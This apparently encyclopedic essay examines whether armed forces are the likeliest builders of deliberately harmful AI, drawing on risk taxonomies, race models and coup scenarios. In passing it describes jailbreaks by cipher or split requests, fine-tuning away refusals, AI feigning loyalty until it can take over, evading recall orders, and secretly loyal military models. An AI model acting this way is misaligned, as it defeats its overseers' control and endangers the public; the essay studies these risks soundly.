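# Military Demand and the Building of Deliberately Harmful AI

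## What counts as a deliberately harmful AI system

A deliberately harmful AI system is one whose builders intend it to injure, destroy, deceive or coerce. Examples include a drone that finds and strikes tanks by itself, a program that breaks into power grids, and one that floods a rival country with forged news. Most writing on AI safety is instead about systems that their makers meant to be useful but that turn out badly.

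In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) complained of this gap and listed eleven kinds of people or organizations that might want to build a harmful system on purpose. The military comes first, with cyber weapons and robot soldiers, followed by governments that want to control people or bring down other governments. Criminals, doomsday cults and business monopolists are also included. The order is not evidence of likelihood, and they called the list far from complete. But armed forces and intelligence services have an evident use for machines that do harm, and they have money. People who worry about AI catastrophes now disagree about military demand, meaning what these institutions ask for, pay for or compel from AI developers. Following that dispute requires knowing how developers shape the behavior of AI models and how many different things "harmful" can mean.

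### Training, fine-tuning and refusal

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each is an artificial neural network with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly its units act on one another. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving.

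Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, gives the model its behaviour. Developers may show the model the sort of answer it should give, or have people rate its answers and then reward the kind they rate well. They train it to refuse harmful requests in the same way, using examples that include disguised requests. Many also add filters, separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers. None of these defences is fully reliable. The same survey cites one exercise that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Known methods include writing the request in cipher and splitting it into parts that look innocent.

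Further fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing, so the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are comparatively easy to remove. The developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples drawn from a stronger one, so a state that wants a harmful system need not spend hundreds of millions on its own model if it can retrain someone else's.

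A usage policy is the developer's set of contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. The model's trained behavior may not match these rules, so it may refuse a task that the contract permits or perform one that the contract forbids. A military customer that wants to avoid the developer's restrictions therefore has to negotiate over both the usage policy and the model's training. The contract term "any lawful use" addresses the usage policy by letting the customer use the model for anything the law allows, even if the policy prohibits it.

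### Malice, misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of advanced AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets a commercial model to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving its overseers persuasive answers that it has the information to recognise as false. The other two categories are mistakes, where the system does not realise that its action will hurt anyone, and structural risks, where harm results from interactions among many organisations and systems and no single one is at fault.

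Misuse and misalignment are both defined relative to the developer's intent, so harm that the developer intends is neither. Suppose a defence laboratory builds a program to black out an enemy city, and an officer uses it to do so. Nobody has misused the program, and it is aligned, because it pursues what its developers and operators intend. This case is usually called malice, though the word leaves open whether the harm is justified. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their four areas cover everything, and a company's plan for its own products would naturally leave this case out. A developer uses refusal training, user monitoring and access limits to restrain other people, and has little reason to use them against itself.

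Alignment therefore does not protect against malicious builders, who need it as much as anyone. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues this for hypothetical systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work. An aligned system of this kind would competently pursue the goals of the malicious people who controlled it, whereas a misaligned one would be of little use to a would-be dictator because he could not rely on it to carry out his plans. The paper defines "misuse" more broadly than DeepMind does, including harm by the people the designers meant to serve. It concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, although other techniques could in principle avoid this.

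Their argument includes the qualification that operators need only a certain degree of alignment, which depends on the circumstances. This matters a good deal for weapons because a system could follow orders well enough to be worth sending into battle but not well enough to stop when the battle is over.

### Yampolskiy's table

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had by then given malice a place of its own. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts dangerous systems by what made them dangerous and by when it happened, before or after deployment, the point at which the makers put a system to work. Three of his causes lie outside the system: somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, and the environment. The fourth is the system itself, when it becomes dangerous by changing its own workings. These are his own examples in shortened form:

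| | On purpose | By mistake | Through the environment | By itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Armed forces build robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons | Designers give the system goals at odds with human values | Researchers obtain a complete AI program from a signal from space | A self-improving system sheds its built-in rules |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical system | The system mishears a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | The system feigns good behaviour until it can take over |

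A drone built as a weapon belongs in the upper "on purpose" cell. For the lower one, Yampolskiy gives the hypothetical example of a program that looks for ways to cure cancer by maximising a score. Somebody changes a plus sign to a minus in the score's formula, and the program starts maximising the number of cancer cases. He also includes cases where someone feeds a safe system false information or orders it to do something illegal, and where a hacker takes over a military robot. A mild real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016. Users goaded it into posting abuse, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recounts that Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after its release.

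Yampolskiy ranks the purposeful routes as the worst because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. He concedes that the line between before and after deployment is less clear in practice than in his table, and fine-tuning has since blurred it further. When an army retrains a commercial model to pick targets, the company that made the model sees a product altered after release, but the army sees a new weapon it has yet to deploy. The two categories still help assign responsibility because they distinguish harm intended by the original maker from harm intended by someone else later.

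### Four kinds of harm, and one drone swarm

Besides causes, debates about military AI concern whom a system harms and whether anyone can stop it. These two questions distinguish four cases. A commanded weapon harms the enemies its owner selects and stops on the owner's order. An indiscriminate weapon harms whoever is within reach. An unstoppable weapon keeps operating after its owner wants it to stop. An inward weapon targets its owner's own population.

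In a hypothetical attack, an officer launches a swarm of 1,000 small drones, each with a camera, an explosive charge and software that recognises armoured vehicles. The officer limits the attack to four square kilometres of enemy ground and thirty minutes. People could hardly steer so many drones by hand, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists a swarm of thousands of micro-drones among the attacks that would be infeasible to direct remotely. The drones therefore select and attack vehicles without further human action, which makes the swarm an autonomous weapon. It is still a commanded weapon, because the officer has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, and can recall the drones by radio.

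Suppose that too many tanks escape. The software attacks only when it estimates at least a 95 per cent chance that it sees a tank, so the engineers lower the threshold to 50 per cent. The swarm then destroys more tanks, but also tractors, buses and an ambulance. Or suppose the ministry drops the list of vehicles and lets the drones attack any warm body inside the marked area. The officer can still call them off at any moment, but the weapon has become indiscriminate. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher John Searle on the extreme version, robots programmed to kill every human being they can recognise.

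Engineers could instead change the radio in the careful version of the swarm. If the enemy jams the link and then learns to send false recall orders, they might remove the receiver. If the army also wants the swarm to hold a valley for weeks, they might add solar panels and delete the time limit. The swarm would still attack only tanks, but if the two governments signed a ceasefire on the third day, it would keep attacking them and its owner could not stop it. Each change would have a decent military reason. Being unable to recall a weapon matters more the longer the weapon operates. Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight either, but the flight lasts only a minute or so.

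A swarm could also escape its owner's control with the receiver in place, if training had produced software that works around a recall order because the order gets in the way of destroying tanks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It separates AI that somebody directs to undermine human control from AI that does so through misalignment, which it calls the more common concern. It lists malicious intent and the belief that people should have less control over AI as possible motives for the deliberate kind. Armed forces could have another motive, which is to make a threat believable. A doomsday device, a weapon that retaliates automatically and that nobody can call off, would be less useful for this if its owner could change his mind.

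The inward version needs hardly any engineering. Somebody replaces the file of vehicle outlines with photographs of protest leaders and moves the marked area to the capital. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that face recognition and navigation, which have many civilian uses, can also be used in autonomous weapons. Even without explosives, the swarm can use its cameras to follow people home and record whom they meet, and Brundage and colleagues thought such surveillance most worrying under authoritarian governments. An inward weapon may be the same machine as the commanded one, and it may be very obedient, which is what the dictator described by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wants. Better control engineering would help against an unstoppable weapon but would not protect the protest leaders.

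### Malevolent AI or a better weapon

Near the end of his paper, Yampolskiy asks how to distinguish a "malevolent AI" from a weapon that is merely somewhat more effective, but he does not answer the question. The distinction matters to him because he sees little hope of preventing people from purposely creating malevolent AI until the law makes it a crime, and a criminal law would have to define it.

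The builder's intent does not work as a test, because the maker of an ordinary anti-tank missile also intends destruction. Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, which suits a study of attacks but would make every working weapon malicious. Moral judgement does not work either, as Yampolskiy's own example shows. People in the West might consider an AI that the Islamic State built to enforce sharia law malevolent, while the Islamic State might think the same of one that the West built to enforce liberal democracy.

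Asking about aim and control is more useful. If a weapon strikes only what its owner selected and stops on command, "more effective weapon" seems a fair description, whatever one thinks of the war. If it cannot distinguish targets or cannot stop, its owner has reason to fear it too. The test has two weaknesses. A weapon used against its owner's own people can pass it easily, so any objection to that weapon must rest on law and politics. An outsider would also struggle to apply the test, because the four swarms share an airframe and differ in a threshold, a radio part and a data file.

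Public disputes over military AI concern different classes of system. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on weapons that choose and fire on targets without human approval, objects to both the commanded swarm and the indiscriminate one, and negotiations between states over autonomous weapons cover the same two. Historians' evidence on whether states have built arms they could not control is relevant to the unstoppable weapon and, in part, to the indiscriminate one. Experiments with models that researchers have fine-tuned to do harm concern how a system might move from one class to another. If narrow training in harm makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, an army that orders a commanded weapon may receive an unstoppable one. Arguments about how strictly anyone tests military AI are mainly about whether a weapon specified as commanded remains so in the field.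 The conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concerns commanded weapons and inward surveillance. Military budgets could encourage developers to build any of the four classes.

A catastrophe can also happen without malice. Brundage and colleagues consider two such cases real and urgent but leave them for separate study. In one, competitors without ill intent race to the bottom on safety. In the other, ever faster autonomous weapons drive a conflict out of control.

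Three views of military demand draw on these distinctions. Yampolskiy argues that the most dangerous AI will be one built to do harm, and that armed forces are its most likely customer. Others think the danger is that states afraid of falling behind a rival will field systems before making them safe. A third group expects military demand to make dangerous systems less likely, because commanders have no use for a weapon they may not be able to control.

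## The view that armed forces are the likeliest source of AI built to harm

Most of the eleven kinds of builder that Pistono and Yampolskiy list lack something they would need. Doomsday cults, psychopaths who want fame and people who hope to die by AI may have the motive, but they seldom have the money or the engineers. Large companies have both, but the law forbids them to sabotage competitors. Armed forces have a motive, money and engineers, and they are legally allowed to build lethal weapons and to do so in secret. The case that they are the most likely source of deliberately harmful AI rests on this combination, and it does not assume that anyone in the military is malicious. A state could have at least five reasons for wanting such a system, and they would lead to rather different systems.

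### Advantage in combat

A missile that flies at one kilometre per second and appears on a ship's radar ten kilometres away arrives in ten seconds. In that time the crew has to notice it, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and fire. Software can do all this in a fraction of a second, so a navy that lets software decide has an advantage over one that waits for an officer. The same speed leaves people less time to catch a mistake. *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes before it recovered. Bombing a city by mistake would do damage that could not be reversed in this way.

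When drones need no pilots, as in the swarm of 1,000, the size of an attack depends mainly on how many drones the factories can produce. A drone that finds its own targets can also fly without the radio signal that a piloted drone needs, which the enemy can jam or trace back to the pilot.

Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that a person still approved each killing by military robots and drones, but that this was a logistical limitation armies could remove at any time. Such approval is indeed a matter of policy, but an army that drops it for speed or numbers still wants to hit the enemy and spare its own troops, so combat mostly gives it reasons to buy weapons it can command. The exception is jamming, because an army that removes a weapon's radio to defeat jamming can no longer recall it.

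### Sabotage and espionage in networks

Operators of sensitive machinery often keep its computers off the internet, a precaution called an air gap, but this does not always work. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel used to attack Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. Saboteurs cannot easily send instructions to a program behind an air gap, so they have to foresee what it will find there and write its responses in advance. They would have to plan less if the program could study an unfamiliar network and choose its own next step, and an intelligence service could use it against many more targets. Spies could also use a program that can identify which documents matter, because copying only a few makes the theft harder to notice.

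Yampolskiy calls such programs hazardous intelligent software. He argues that viruses and spyware are already designed to do harm, and that malware with real intelligence would pose risks that ordinary malware does not.

People who hold this kind of access may also be inclined to use it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer put military officers, government officials and academics into a tense crisis and let some groups exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system. Many did, and in one version between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage went on to launch a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, so the percentages are weak evidence about real governments. But they do suggest that having a hidden program in an enemy's command system could tempt a government to strike first, even if it regards the program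 as insurance.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Suppose one country promises to destroy another with nuclear weapons if it attacks. After an attack, the first country's leader has good reason to break that promise, because retaliation will not bring anybody back and may provoke a further strike. The enemy can foresee this and may decide that the threat is empty.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research organisation close to the US Air Force, described a machine that would retaliate against a nuclear attack without depending on the American president's decision. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints the passage from his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In Kahn's example, the United States spends, say, $10 billion on a device that can destroy all human life. It buries the device thousands of feet underground, where no enemy can disable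 it, and connects it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. Programmers set the computer to trigger the device if, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American soil. The government also has to tell the Soviet Union about the device, because it can deter Soviet leaders only if they know that an attack would kill their own people too.

Kahn next imagined using the machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if the Soviets violated any part of it. But the Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

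Kahn meant all this as a caricature, to show where the common assumption that any nuclear war would be total and automatic led. According to a Hudson Institute summary of his work, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is frightening and inexorable, but Kahn pointed out that a coding error could set it off. He rejected it above all because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, with no chance to intervene. He did not think adding a human trigger would improve it enough, because neither the United States nor its allies would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

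Kahn had once worried that some colonel would turn the idea into an official requirement, but he found that almost everyone rejected it. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender, than adopt it. Apart from morality and a natural dislike of weapons aimed at one's own population, the main reason he gave was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both status quo powers, with much to lose and no need to gamble.

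That reason does not cover a state that wants to overturn the status quo, or a ruler who is about to lose everything. A smaller device would also avoid part of Kahn's objection. He described one, a "homicide pact" in which each side automatically destroys the other, and thought it more dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat of this more limited sort. In September 2023 they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against the use of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Half then read that Putin had threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon and would make the final decision himself. The other half read that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.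 After the vague warning, 35 per cent of respondents thought a nuclear strike more likely than not if NATO ignored it. That share rose to 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Those who read about the automated system put the probability of a strike 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more inclined to give way, with 20 per cent strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

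Two further experiments, with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 Members of Parliament, used milder wording that left out who or what would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation across all three "somewhat inconsistent" and do not recommend building such a system. A real adversary would also have to believe that the machine had no hidden off switch, whereas respondents in the first experiment had no reason to suspect one. Still, the experiments give some support to the idea that an aggressive state could gain from giving up control, and Kahn's argument does not rule out such a state. The Soviet Union did build a partly automatic retaliation system, although it left the final launch to an officer in a bunker.

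### Forces at home that never refuse an order

A general who wants to close parliament needs drivers to bring troops into the capital, soldiers to point rifles at their fellow citizens, and clerks to keep paying salaries. Any of them may refuse, stall or call a journalist. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, therefore begins with how people stage coups without AI.

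*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report Davidson had written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the people whose cooperation a usurper now needs, so those people could no longer stop him by refusing. A head of state or a commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. The head of an AI project could make systems secretly loyal to himself and supply them to others, such as military robots that pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Senior people in a company or a government could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could oppose them.

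Proposed remedies include enforced rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and requiring governments to buy from several independent suppliers. A model that refused to help with a coup, whoever gave the order, would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. A would-be dictator therefore has a reason to demand a model that doesn't refuse, or to fine-tune the refusals away.

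This is perhaps the most troubling of the five reasons, because the purchase can look ordinary. The robots that surround a parliament may be ones the army bought to guard a border. However, the full scenario requires AI that can replace nearly everyone. A force that still depends on human mechanics, drivers and technicians keeps part of the old safeguard.

The inward weapon has to obey its owner, while Yampolskiy fears a system hostile to everyone, but a reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong suggests how the first could lead to an AI that serves no one. The commenter argues that someone who has AI seize power for him must trust it to do so and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, he has made it very easy for the AI to take power for itself.

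### Deniability

Governments sometimes want to do harm without admitting it. A captured agent or soldier may expose them, by talking or by appearing on the enemy's television. Nobody can interrogate a program, although investigators can study its code. Yampolskiy warned that people could create malicious software to commit crimes while avoiding legal responsibility, and he mentioned a program that bought illegal goods from hidden websites. The list he wrote with Pistono also includes criminals who want a proxy to take the risk for them.

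A state that used such a proxy could conceal that the system was its own, or admit ownership and blame a malfunction. If an autonomous drone killed a foreign politician, the government that had sent it could claim that the software had picked the wrong person. Pistono and Yampolskiy also imagine governments that believe they are fighting terrorists and, in their paranoia, attack one another. In their scenario a malevolent AI acting for itself causes this confusion, but a state that hid its attacks well could do the same.

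A program that reports to its makers or waits for their orders leaves evidence that can be traced to them. Makers who want to deny responsibility for a weapon therefore have a reason to cut off contact with it, but then they cannot recall it.

The five reasons call for different systems, because some of the properties they require conflict. A state that makes a threat has to announce whose weapon it is, so it cannot also deny responsibility for it. A ruler who wants obedient troops would not want machines that ignore him. Armed forces may well want several kinds of deliberately harmful AI, but they would want to keep control of most of them.

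### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy reaches a stronger conclusion, that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind of all. His reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. Armed forces pay for much AI research.
2. What they buy is harmful on purpose, chiefly robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons.
3. Anyone who builds a harmful system on purpose can also build in every flaw that other developers produce by accident.
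4. A purposely harmful system is therefore the worst case, and the hardest to defend against.

He made a stronger claim about funding, writing that militaries paid for most AI researchers. He gave no figures, but the weaker claim is enough for the argument.

A considerable strength of this view is that Yampolskiy does not have to show that AI would turn against its makers by itself, which is the most disputed claim in the field. Sceptics of AI risk often reply that the dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear in the finished systems, but that reply fails when the makers want the danger and will keep working until they get it.

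Yampolskiy and Pistono also explain why defence would be hard. Safety researchers might be able to repair a malevolent AI if they had access to it, but its builders would presumably design it to resist repair. Yampolskiy adds that little could be done once AI systems are widespread. He mentions a proposal to have a benevolent superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, in place early enough to prevent others from building malevolent ones. He thinks this would very likely fail, partly because the benevolent system might not arrive first.

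### No oversight, and secrecy

Pistono and Yampolskiy also ask what would help such a builder succeed. Many kinds of carelessness would help, such as connecting an untested system to the internet or putting it in charge of power plants or nuclear weapons. They discuss two conditions in detail.

One is the absence of oversight. They have in mind a board of experts that would review research proposals and stop, or at least slow, any that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems of every kind. A malicious group would want to prevent such a board from being set up. It could spread doubt about the dangers, as others have done about climate change, or it could bribe or flatter the government of one small country into staying outside a treaty that all the major nations had signed.

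The other condition is secrecy, because outsiders who cannot read a program's source code cannot find what somebody has hidden in it. Pistono and Yampolskiy note that intelligence agencies have tampered with commercial software and hardware, sometimes without the manufacturer's knowledge. They would like AI code to be open, but they concede that this would also help people with little skill turn a safe system into a harmful one, and they have no solution.

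A cult or a criminal would have to work hard to secure these two conditions, but a defence ministry already has much of both. It can classify a project in the name of national security, which Pistono and Yampolskiy list among the covers a malicious group could use, and its government decides which treaties to sign. This strongly supports the claim that armed forces are the most likely to build deliberately harmful AI, but it gives less support to the claim that what they build will be badly made, since a project kept secret from the public can still have strict inspectors of its own.

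### From a weapon to an enemy of everyone

Step 3 of Yampolskiy's argument is true in a limited sense. A malicious builder can choose any design that a careless one might produce by accident, so the worst system a malicious builder can make is at least as bad as the worst a careless one can. We can't infer from this how often either will happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that armies field 100 purposely harmful systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that companies release 10,000 ordinary ones, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance. Each military system is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe, but the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 from the armies and 2 from the companies.

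A military customer also does not want most of the flaws in Yampolskiy's table. A drone that misheard commands, dropped its built-in rules and pretended to be loyal until it could take over would be useless to the army that ordered it.

A second difficulty is that Yampolskiy shows only that armed forces want weapons that harm an enemy. His argument requires that they also want his worst case, systems that are "maximally unfriendly by design", such as the robots that Searle imagined. Kahn's experience suggests that they do not, since the officials he spoke to refused to consider a machine that would kill everyone. The malevolent AI that Pistono and Yampolskiy imagine is also not much like a military purchase. They think it would avoid open force, which people notice, and would prefer to hide behind a network of ordinary companies while it gained control of markets and governments.

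States can also defend against an enemy's weapon by threatening, bargaining with or defeating its owner. They cannot do this with a system that serves nobody, which is a reason to think that misalignment would be harder to defend against than malice. Deniable weapons pose a similar problem, because their victims may not know whom to threaten.

The best reply is Pistono and Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody has to want the destruction of humanity, because the wish to subjugate some group or gain an advantage over someone is enough to make a malevolent AI desirable. An AI that enabled one state to enslave another would be a catastrophe even if it obeyed its owner perfectly. A weapon can also change hands or purposes after an army has paid for its dangerous abilities. Pistono and Yampolskiy expect AI systems that let users insert their own goals, and Yampolskiy lists people who might tamper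 with a system during development, including programmers and janitors.

This reply supports much of the view. Armed forces are probably the most likely customers for AI meant to harm a great many people, and several of their reasons for wanting it are also reasons to weaken their own control over it. But the reply does not show that they would order a system hostile to everyone, or that such a system is more likely to result from deliberate design than from accident.

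### Yampolskiy's later position

Yampolskiy himself now puts less weight on malice. In an interview with the Info-Tech Research Group, he said that as long as AI is a tool, the concern is malevolent people who use it to create a new virus or to break into nuclear power plants and military systems. Once AI can act on its own as an agent, he regards the AI itself as the adversary. "It doesn't take a malevolent human to abuse this technology," he said in another interview, which The Singju Post transcribed.

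By September 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he had come to describe malevolent actors and hacking as two of the many ways safety measures could fail. He argued that nobody could control a general superintelligence, because that would require a safety system that never failed, and he called for a permanent ban on building general superintelligence.

If he is right about this, the builder's intentions matter much less than he thought in 2015. An army that ordered a superintelligence as an obedient weapon would be in no better position than a company that ordered one to cure diseases. Military demand could still be dangerous, mainly because it funds AI capability. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, expresses such demand without malice towards humanity. It calls on the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and to avert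 the existential risks that would remain for whoever won.

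## The view that the danger comes from haste and rivalry, not from malice

On this view, military demand is dangerous mainly because it makes developers hurry, and a state can cause a catastrophe that nobody in its government wanted. For example, an officer who wants his country to win the race to AGI may want a perfectly safe machine but still end up with a dangerous one, because testing takes months and he believes a rival is only weeks behind.

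In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) hold a strong version of this view. They take malicious use seriously, but they think an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover, would most probably happen because rivals could not agree to stop racing. They put races first because of how likely races are to end badly, whereas Yampolskiy put malice first because of how bad a malicious builder's worst system could be.

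### A race in which everyone prefers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

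A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, but even then it gains nothing from a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level slightly below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

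- If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- If it overtakes, it can expect just under *s* − Δ.

The follower gains by overtaking when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. As long as the leader's safety is above Δ/*e*, the follower will cut its own precautions to get ahead, and the leader will have to cut too. The cutting stops when the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*, because the leader would lose the race if it took more precautions and has no reason to take fewer. If Δ/*e* is greater than 1, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

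If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.4, the follower can beat a leader that starts with complete safety by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. Winning is then worth almost 0.8 to the follower, while a win for the leader is worth 0.6 to it, so the follower overtakes. Both teams then gradually cut their precautions until the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The follower could still win with a level just under 0.3, but a win for the leader is now worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it, so it gives up, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent.

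With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster rises to 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The teams' skills are the same in all three cases, which differ only in how much the teams mind losing.

Military demand matters here because a government that expects to be conquered if it loses the race minds losing far more than a company that expects to lose some customers. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, though some wartime governments might have that preference.

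### More rivals and better spies

The model also covers any number of teams and three levels of knowledge. It assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of a disaster at µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

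| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk. So does knowing where teams stand in the race, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would win the race. Without that knowledge, the same cut would only slightly improve its chances. An intelligence service that reports on a rival's progress may therefore make the race more dangerous.

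There are two exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own. For two teams with µ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.2, the formulas give a 35 per cent chance of disaster instead of 72 per cent. And when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the risk. With µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

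A race to build AGI could have many entrants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few of the 72 can have been close to the front, and a team with no chance of winning puts little pressure on the leader.

Racing leaves every team worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a team's expected payoff before it learns its own capability. For two teams with µ = 2, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge, this payoff is 0.29. If both could commit to complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.5. But neither can trust the other to keep that commitment.

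### Later models and an experiment

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and one of them wins everything. Later models let developers choose repeatedly. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer who ignores precautions advances faster in every round but alone bears the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that an unsafe developer is caught. If an unsafe team works three times as fast as a safe one, it takes three-quarters of the benefit when undetected and nothing when caught. A one-in-three chance of detection is then enough to bring both teams' expected shares to one half, before the cost of the precautions. Inspection could therefore remove much of the reward for haste, but governments are especially unwilling to let outsiders inspect their weapons projects.

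More models appeared in 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that an industry with more developers puts a larger share of a fixed pool of resources into speed. This agrees with Armstrong's result for most cases. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to approach a safety threshold, where a disaster would hit both. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

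The point about hidden capabilities and Armstrong's finding that ignorance is safer concern different situations, though they seem to conflict. In a single contest, information mainly shows a team how small a cut in safety would let it win. When two rivals have agreed to go slowly for years, each presumably needs to see that the other is keeping its word. Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements require. This is awkward for armed forces, because secrecy might make a race without an agreement safer while making an agreement harder to reach.

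All these models assume that developers calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a risk that only the player bore. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Attitude to risk alone did not explain the players' unsafe choices. Their own early choices, their opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind also mattered.

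The players had no generals, lawyers or inspectors to restrain them, so the experiment is weak evidence about defence ministries. But other people would bear part of the harm from a real AI disaster, which would make the unsafe choice more tempting than it was in the laboratory.

### A 10 per cent chance of extinction

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders in such a race who estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, and that holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Since nations often see war as a struggle for survival, Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders might accept the 10 per cent chance of extinction.

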